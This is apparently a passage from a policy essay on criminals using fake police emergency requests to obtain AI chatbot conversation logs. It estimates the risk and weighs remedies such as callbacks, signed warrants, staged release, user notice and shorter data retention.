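An AI company also has more reason than a phone company to release content in an emergency. Police looking for a missing child mostly want to know where a phone is, and a phone company can tell them without revealing what anyone said. An AI company may have only a rough idea of a user's location, and in many emergencies its most useful information is what the user wrote, such as a plan, a name or a suicide note. Most known frauds produced only account details, but this offers limited reassurance about AI companies, because the companies deceived in those cases could often answer the request without opening anyone's messages.

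A careful reviewer can still limit the damage by releasing an address and login records but not the conversations. How often reviewers do this is unknown.

### A rough estimate of wrongful disclosures

OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in six months, which would be 56 a year at the same pace. The number of wrongful disclosures a year would be 56 multiplied by the share of requests that are fake and by the share of fakes that reviewers grant, but nobody has published either share.

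| Share of requests that are fake | Fakes a year | Wrongful disclosures a year if reviewers grant 10% of fakes | If they grant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 1.7 | 8.4 |

If 1 percent of requests to OpenAI were fake and 10 percent of the fakes succeeded, the company would make one wrongful disclosure about every 18 years. If 30 percent were fake, it would make one about every seven months at the same success rate.

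The 28 comes from OpenAI, and the other figures are assumptions. The 1 percent is a guess. The 30 percent is the share of emergency requests that failed a check at Kodex in 2024, and many of those may have come from real officers. The 10 percent matches the share of all emergency requests that OpenAI granted in late 2025, but fake requests could succeed more or less often. They might succeed more often because an impostor has time to prepare, while a tired officer may explain a real emergency badly.

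These figures also cover disclosures of any kind of data, not only conversations. If half of the disclosures included conversations, the range at a 10 percent success rate would fall to between 0.03 and 0.8 logs a year.

The estimate would grow with the number of requests. If OpenAI received emergency requests at Apple's late 2025 rate, about 6,700 a year, the same assumptions would give between 7 and 200 wrongful disclosures a year. If requests kept growing at the early 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach Apple's level in about two and a half years. Growth from such a small base often slows, so this projection is a warning about the possible scale but a poor forecast.

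The calculation's main weakness is that it ties the number of fakes to the number of genuine requests. Criminals send fakes when they think they can profit, regardless of how many real requests police send. The group that fooled Charter claimed to have made as many as 500 requests to various companies. If a similar group sent 50 to one AI company and 10 percent succeeded, it would obtain data on five people, however few requests the company normally received. The risk could stay near zero for years and then rise sharply within a month.

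### Other ways to get the same logs

A criminal who wants someone's conversations has other options, and most of them don't involve the police.

| Route | Main obstacle | What it could expose | Would the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake emergency request | The company's reviewer | Whatever the reviewer releases | Perhaps, but possibly much later |
| Stolen password | A second login step, if the user has turned it on | Everything visible in the account | Perhaps, from a login alert |
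| Malware on the user's device | Security software | Chats on screen and saved logins | Often not |
| Breach at the company | The company's own security | Possibly millions of accounts | Usually, once the company discovers it and reports it |
| Civil lawsuit | A judge, and objections from the other side | Chats relevant to the case | Usually, before disclosure |

A stolen password is probably the most common danger for an ordinary user. Someone who signs in with it can read years of conversations without having to convince the company to release them. The malware that copied police officers' portal logins from infected computers takes any passwords it finds, including those for AI assistants. A jealous partner may not need malware, because the couple may share a laptop. Since a successful emergency request is advertised at $1,000 or more, most criminals would presumably try the password first.

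A breach would affect far more people than a fake emergency data request, which normally concerns one person or a few. The harm to each person might be smaller, because a thief with millions of logs has no particular interest in most of their owners, while someone who sends a fake request has already chosen a victim.

Conversations can also become public by mistake. Lukens, a police chief who writes about AI, describes a short-lived OpenAI experiment that made ChatGPT conversations searchable on Google, although the users had not meant the public to see them. Strangers could read them without impersonating anyone.

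The best-documented exposures of conversation logs have come from civil lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for lawyers seeking user data in civil cases, and says it notifies users before disclosing anything, where this is legal and appropriate. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the growing use of chat logs in court as a harm to privacy (*Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases*, 2026). Unlike emergency disclosures, legal proceedings give the user, or someone acting for the user, a chance to object.

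The most public example comes from the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on December 8. She allowed only narrow redactions and withheld exchanges that gave advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep the logs sealed. The magazine Mother Jones had already published leaked material that it reported to be some of the conversations, relying in part on unnamed sources.

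OpenAI also argued that the SCA protected the logs, and The Canadian Press reports that Corley found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding is more direct than anything in the other 2026 rulings and goes against what most specialists expect. But it does not establish that the Act excludes AI assistants, because it came in a dispute about sealing court records, where the party that wants secrecy has to make the case. The finding also makes it more awkward for OpenAI to rely on the Act's good-faith defence if an impostor deceives it.

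Forged legal process may be a greater threat to conversation logs than fake emergency requests. OpenAI received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, five times the number of emergency requests, and it granted most content requests in late 2025. A forged warrant would arrive among many other requests, and the case of the stalker who deceived Verizon shows that a company may not discover a forgery in time.

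### Is the risk small?

There is a good case that the exposure is small. OpenAI receives about one emergency request a week, so its staff have time to examine each one for as long as the claimed emergency allows. In late 2025 they turned down nine out of ten. Requests have to come through a portal that is not publicly known to have released data to an impostor. Criminals who want money can get an address from a phone company or a bank statement from a financial firm, and either is easier to use than a stranger's questions about a rash or a cover letter. Far more people will almost certainly have their chats read by a partner who knows their phone's passcode than by someone impersonating police.

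The weakest part of this case is that it relies on OpenAI's figures. Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI belong to companies that receive tens of thousands of government requests in six months. A reviewer at one of these companies who believes a claimed emergency is real might release a person's chats along with their email, even if the request did not mention an AI assistant. Such a disclosure would not appear in any count of requests about AI, so the number of logs at risk through these companies could be much larger than OpenAI's 28 requests suggest.

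The comparison with stolen passwords is also less reassuring for some people. Someone in the position of Marta, the invented woman in hiding from her husband, may have changed her passwords, replaced her phone and stopped sharing a computer. These precautions block easier ways into her account, but they don't stop a fake emergency request, because the company itself hands over the data. Deleting old conversations would help, but she may need them for a court case. An average across all users doesn't show that this fraud is most useful against people who have already protected themselves.

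The risk to most people who use an AI assistant is probably very small today, and much smaller than the risk of a stolen password. This is largely because police rarely send AI companies emergency requests and criminals have not yet shown much interest in the logs. Both could change. Police interest is already growing, and a criminal who discovered that a conversation log was worth more than an address would have good reason to advertise it.

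## What would reduce the risk without failing people in real emergencies?

AI companies still receive few emergency data requests, so they can tighten their procedures now with little disruption. Some remedies make it harder to impersonate an officer, some limit what a company releases, and others help it discover the fraud before the criminal has made much use of the data. The main potential drawback is delay in a real emergency, but several of these remedies cause none.

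### Confirming who is asking

Kodex and Dataminr both recommend callbacks, which would catch most requests sent from lookalike addresses or hijacked mailboxes. A law could make callbacks compulsory before any emergency disclosure, but it would have to allow for small stations where nobody answers at 3 a.m. The company could then try the county's dispatch centre or the state police, who can often reach a local officer by radio. If that also fails, the reviewer has to decide on the available evidence, because a rule that forbade disclosure until somebody answered would eventually lead to a death.

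A national register of police agencies would speed up the call to verify a request. It would list each agency's official web domain and a phone number answered day and night, with a public body vouching for the entries. A reviewer could then spot a lookalike address without having to judge whether an unfamiliar department's website is real. A request from a hijacked mailbox would still match the register, so the company would have to call anyway. The register would also need constant upkeep, because a wrong number wastes time in an emergency. Kodex already runs something similar as a private business, but a public version would be open to every company and would not depend on one vendor staying online.

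Better logins for police accounts would prevent many of the hijackings. A physical security key, or a passkey stored on the officer's device, works only with the genuine website, so an officer who lands on a fake login page has no password to give away. It also protects officers who reuse passwords, which a hacker quoted by Route Fifty said criminals exploit. But the hacker also said that others break into a department's own systems and create new mailboxes there, which an officer's security key would not prevent.

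These logins cause no delay unless an officer has lost the key. Police departments bear the cost, and some have only a handful of officers and no technical staff. Companies could encourage departments to adopt the logins by requiring a callback for any emergency request that doesn't come from a portal account using one. Congress could pay for the keys through the grants it already gives to police.

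### Signing court orders, and signing requests

A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued a document and whether anyone has altered it. In July 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, which would have required federal courts to digitally sign warrants and similar orders. Other states would no longer have had to honour unsigned orders from state and tribal courts. The government would have offered courts a free signing service that worked at any hour and from home, and companies could have checked the signatures for free.

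The bill would have exposed the forged warrants that the stalker sent to Verizon. It also covered orders to seize a web address, so it would probably have helped against the forged order that took Kodex offline in 2025. But the technical standards were due two years after the bill became law, and signatures would have become compulsory six to eight years after that, so a bill passed in 2021 would have taken full effect between 2029 and 2031. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day Wyden introduced it, and ProPublica (2021) lists no action after that.

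The bill would not have covered fake emergency requests. It would have required signatures only on a "covered order", which meant any of 17 listed kinds of court order, plus any other type that the federal judiciary's governing body chose to add. Judges don't issue emergency data requests, so no court could sign one. Subpoenas are not on the list either, although Wyden said he had written the bill to stamp out forged warrants and subpoenas.

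Press coverage blurred the distinction between court orders and emergency requests. Route Fifty described the bill as a measure against counterfeit emergency requests. Wyden may have encouraged the confusion, because his statement to KrebsOnSecurity (2022) mentioned "forged emergency orders" and then pointed to his legislation. He was particularly worried about hacked foreign police accounts, a problem that a bill about American courts could not have fixed. Making only court orders hard to forge would also give criminals who now forge warrants more reason to fake emergencies.

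Signed warrants could still reduce the need for emergency requests. Gidari (2016), in *The Mandatory Emergency Disclosure Sinkhole Exception to the Email Privacy Act*, points out that an officer in any federal district can phone a magistrate for a warrant at any hour. The FBI agent's testimony in the New Mexico case about waits of days or weeks suggests that the delay often comes after the warrant is signed. A company that could verify a signed warrant in seconds, and treated it as urgent, could answer it almost as fast as an emergency request. Officers would still need the emergency route when nobody suspects a crime, as in most suicide threats, because a search warrant normally requires evidence of a crime.

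Police agencies could also digitally sign their requests. Federal law already treats a subpoena from the cybersecurity agency CISA as invalid without a digital signature, but extending the practice to 18,000 jurisdictions, and then to foreign police, would be a much larger job. Once in place, signing would add seconds to a request and make a lookalike email address useless, though a thief who controlled an officer's computer might still be able to sign.

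Another idea in Wyden's bill would carry over more easily. The bill would have removed the good-faith defence in the Stored Communications Act (SCA) from companies that obeyed unsigned orders and protected companies that refused them from punishment. Congress could similarly let a company keep the defence after an emergency request only if it had confirmed the requester's identity through contact details it found itself, or could show that it had tried and run out of time. Unlike *Alexander*, this would give companies a financial reason to check who is asking, although arbitration clauses in customer contracts would weaken that incentive.

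No later bill appears to require anyone to authenticate an emergency data request. The closest is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden and three other senators introduced in March 2026. It would regulate what federal agencies collect, keep and report when companies make emergency disclosures, but would leave the emergency exception unchanged for state and local police.

### Releasing less at a time

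Since the emergency exception covers only data related to the emergency, a company should never hand over a whole account. It can also release data in stages, starting with what identifies or locates the person and adding conversations only if the officer explains why those details are not enough. Impostors could still get data this way, but it would be much less useful for extortion.

Microsoft's older figures suggest this is workable. According to Gidari, Microsoft received 146 emergency requests in the second half of 2015, released content in 8 percent of them and only non-content data in 54 percent, and rejected about a fifth. So roughly one in eight of its disclosures included something a customer had written. Some officers may have asked only for account details, so the figures don't prove that reviewers held messages back, but they do show that police could use the emergency route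 without reading people's mail in most cases.

Releasing data in stages works better in some emergencies than in others. Suppose a student sends a friend a goodbye message, and the friend tells the police that the student has been confiding in an AI assistant. A phone company can probably do more than the AI company to help the police find the student, so the reviewer can usefully ask whether they have tried it. If they have no phone number, the AI company's account details may include one. The police need the conversation only if the student is not where the other data indicate, and then the last few hours of it will probably be enough.

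A planned attack is different. Suppose a parent reports that a former pupil intends to shoot people at a school. The police may already know who he is and where he lives, but they don't know the date, the target or whether he means it. His conversations may be the only place where he has written about this.

| | Suicide threat | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| What police most need to learn | Where the person is | Whether the plan is real, and when and where it would happen |
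| What to release first | Name, phone number, address, recent login locations | Name and address, if police do not have them |
| When conversations are justified | The first release has not led police to the person | The officer can say what the conversations might settle |
| Sensible time span | The last few hours, or a day | From the first mention of the plan |
| What to withhold | Older chats, saved memories, uploaded files | Conversations about anything else |

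The Tumbler Ridge case shows why a fixed limit on how far back a release can go would be a mistake. OpenAI banned the attacker's first account about eight months before the shooting, so a rule that released only the last two days of conversation would have missed what its staff had found alarming. A short default that a second reviewer can extend for a stated reason would work both when recent messages are enough and when older ones are needed. Each extension would add a few minutes.

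Releasing only part of a conversation can also mislead, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says happened when police received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A company that releases a passage should include both sides of the exchange and enough of the earlier conversation to show what prompted it. Someone at the company has to read the log to choose the passage. That intrudes on the user's privacy, but less than sending the whole log to a stranger would.

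Releasing location first protects people from extortion, but its serious weakness is that it could give stalkers the address they want. For someone like Marta, who is hiding from her husband, the danger would come in the first stage.

A company could deal with this by sending the location to the police where the person is, through a number it has looked up itself, and telling the original requester that it has done so. Local officers would make the visit anyway. OpenAI already sends its own warnings through the FBI and has promised direct contacts with Canadian police forces, so some of the necessary channels exist. The extra step would take minutes, and sometimes longer across a border. An impostor could still cause a police visit, which comes close to swatting, so the company should tell the local officers that it has not confirmed the original request.

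The *Government Surveillance Reform Act* would put some of these limits into law. Federal agencies would have to collect only the data needed for the specific purpose, remove personal details where possible, and keep nothing after the investigation ended. These limits are reasonable for real federal agents, but they would not bind state and local police, who send most emergency requests. An impostor would ignore them, so limits meant to stop impostors have to bind the company.

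### Checking afterwards

Checks after the disclosure cannot undo it, but they cost nothing while someone is in danger.

The simplest measure is to tell the user about the request. Apple's 90-day limit on delaying notice is better than the open-ended promises of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a limit of about 30 days, which a company could extend for a recorded reason, would be better still. Some extensions would be essential, for example to prevent an automatic email from telling a violent man that police asked about him on the day his wife disappeared.

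Two bills from 2026 address notice to customers but would not solve this problem. The Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) says the latest Email Privacy Act would permit providers to tell customers about government requests unless a court forbids it. That would help little, because companies can already give notice and choose to delay it. The Government Surveillance Transparency Act, as FedScoop describes it, would make law enforcement notify the targets of subpoenas and court-ordered surveillance, but an emergency data request is neither. Police also cannot give notice of a fake request they don't know about, so the duty to notify has to fall on the company.

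Requiring the agency to go to court afterwards would catch more fake requests. Just Security's *Beware of the Emergency Exception Loophole in the Email Privacy Act* contrasts emergency data requests with emergency wiretaps, for which the government must apply to a court within 48 hours, and emergency foreign intelligence surveillance, for which it has seven days. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act* would require federal officers who take data from a car in an emergency to apply for a warrant within 48 hours, but it has no similar requirement when they obtain someone's messages in an emergency.

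Supporters of court review usually want it as a check on real officers, but it would also expose impostors if the agency had to send the company proof of the filing. A criminal using a stolen agency email account would have no court filing to cite. If no proof arrived within a week, the company would call the agency, learn that no officer had made the request, and warn the customer while the warning could still help.

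The burden on police looks manageable. Verizon received about 35,000 emergency requests in six months, or about four a year for each American police jurisdiction. Requests to other companies would add to this, and large cities would have far more than four. Where nobody suspects a crime, there would be no grounds for a warrant, so a judge could instead review whether the emergency was genuine.

Published counts would show whether the other measures work. Companies could report how many requests they found to be fake, how many of those they had already honoured, and how many emergency disclosures included content, all without slowing a rescue. Wyden asked technology companies and federal agencies in 2022 how hackers were abusing these requests, but Apple and Verizon still publish no count of fake ones. Some companies have also published less over time about emergency requests in general. Gidari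 could quote separate figures for Google and Microsoft in 2016, but by 2022 neither company gave one.

A company can only count the fakes it has discovered. Comparing its records with the agencies' would reveal others, because a disclosure that no agency has a record of receiving probably went to someone else. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act* would move toward this by making every federal agency publish how many accounts it had received data from under the emergency exception. Gidari noted in 2016 that nobody had made the Justice Department's existing reports public. The Act's counts would not name the companies and would leave out state and local police, so nobody could use them to find disclosures that no agency received.

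### Keeping less to release

Companies could also store less. If ChatGPT deleted chats after 18 months by default, as Gemini does, a person with four years of conversations would lose about five-eighths of them. This would rarely hinder the response to a real emergency, because the messages that help to find someone are usually recent. Users would lose old work they expected to keep, although a company could warn them first and let them save what they wanted. A shorter default would help most when a careless reviewer released everything, and would make no difference when the reviewer already limited disclosure to two days of messages.

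Encryption goes further by leaving the company with data it cannot read. A company can store a user's history under a key that only the user's devices hold. The model still has to read a message to answer it, so the company also needs private processing. The user's device encrypts the message and sends it to a sealed environment on the company's servers, which the company's staff cannot look into. The model reads the message there and sends back an encrypted reply. Meta's Incognito Chat works roughly like this and keeps no copy. Abdalla reports that participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion saw a role for these techniques but cautioned that the protection depends on how a company implements them.

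A fake emergency request for conversations that the company cannot read would produce account details at most. So would a genuine one, and in the case of the planned school attack the police would lose the evidence they most needed. The company would also be unable to spot threats itself. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that an automated system at OpenAI first flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's posts. OpenAI's referrals to the police all depend on its ability to read what users write.

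There is no documented case of a fake emergency request obtaining a conversation log, so it would be hard to justify making every conversation unreadable to the company because of this fraud alone. Private processing is easier to justify when it also protects people's conversations from breaches, lawsuits and curious employees. The justification would be strongest for companion apps and health features, where people confide the most.

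Some compromises keep part of the safety benefit. Software inside the sealed environment could recognize talk of suicide or violence and offer a crisis line or end the conversation without anyone reading it, but this would not warn a potential victim. A company could also keep chats flagged for abuse in a separate store that the staff who answer emergency requests cannot open without a senior colleague's approval. This would protect the conversations users most want to hide, but it would cause a short delay when a flagged chat is relevant to an emergency.

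Memory features are harder to reconcile with storing less data, because they are meant to carry details from one conversation to the next. Storing the notes on the user's own device would keep them out of the company's reach, but a user who lost the device could lose them too. A company that keeps the notes on its servers can at least exclude them from emergency disclosures by default, since a summary of what someone once said about their health will seldom help to find them in an emergency.

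### Laws that would force companies to disclose

Some proposals would make fake emergency requests more powerful by forcing companies to hand over data in emergencies. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for stored messages of any age. Police and the Justice Department wanted the bill to include such a requirement for emergencies, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Senator Jeff Sessions proposed an amendment to add one. In June 2016, *Bill to Require Warrants to Read Old Emails May Be Dead* (Shackford, 2016) reported that Senate amendments might have killed the bill.

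Under the Sessions amendment, an officer would have had to state the facts of the emergency under penalty of perjury, and the company would have had to comply. No court would have reviewed the request afterwards. The threat of perjury might restrain some officers, but it would not deter an impostor, who is already committing several crimes under someone else's name.

Police argued that voluntary disclosure was unreliable. A law enforcement witness told the Senate in September 2015 that some providers never released records without legal process. Gidari says the witness could not name any such provider. He also reports that when companies question the facts behind an emergency request, the agency often withdraws it and sometimes soon returns with legal process. Gidari was arguing against the amendment and gave no count of these withdrawals, but his account is consistent with the cases in which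 courts later found that officers had exaggerated.

There is a similar dispute over the federal Kelsey Smith Act, which would require phone companies to give police a phone's location in an emergency, as some state laws already do. EFF opposes it in *The Kelsey Smith Act Would Force Cell Providers to Turn Private User Data Over to Law Enforcement*, citing a 2010 report by the Justice Department's inspector general. The report found that the FBI had used emergency requests for phone records where no life was at risk, including in three investigations of leaks to the press. In testimony for the ACLU, Wessler warned that compulsory disclosure would make such abuse easier. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wants providers to remain free to refuse requests that lack supporting facts.

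The police still have a strong argument, since Kelsey Smith's phone company took days and a victim may have only hours. Crisis workers have even less time, because someone thinking about suicide may act within minutes, and a counsellor whose caller hangs up may have only a number or a username to give the police. A law that covers only location is also much less dangerous than one that covers everything a person has written. But even a location-only law removes the best defence against impostors if it punishes delay without protecting the time a company spends on a callback.

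Canada is considering other legal requirements for AI companies. The Logic, a business news site, reported after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the government might require them to report suspected imminent violence. Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* adds that the bill includes crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a separate one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

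The law professor Michael Geist, writing on michaelgeist.ca (2026), warned that making AI companies responsible for reporting private conversations to the police creates its own risks. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that companies see fragments of language without the context that police have. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chat. A legal duty to report would push companies to pass on ambiguous remarks, which police would have to sort through.

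A reporting duty would also push companies to read more conversations and keep them longer, leaving more for impostors to request. It would be very hard to combine with private processing. If Canada adopts a reporting duty, it could limit how much companies keep by letting them delete conversations they have reviewed and decided not to report.

Lawmakers could set a deadline for answering emergency requests without requiring companies to grant them. A company would have to keep a trained person on call day and night, acknowledge a request within minutes, and grant it or give a reason for refusing within an hour or so. Gidari says large providers often reply within an hour already, so the duty would mainly affect small ones, such as start-ups that run companion apps. These could share an on-call service. The person on call could still phone the police station to check that a request was real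 before granting it.
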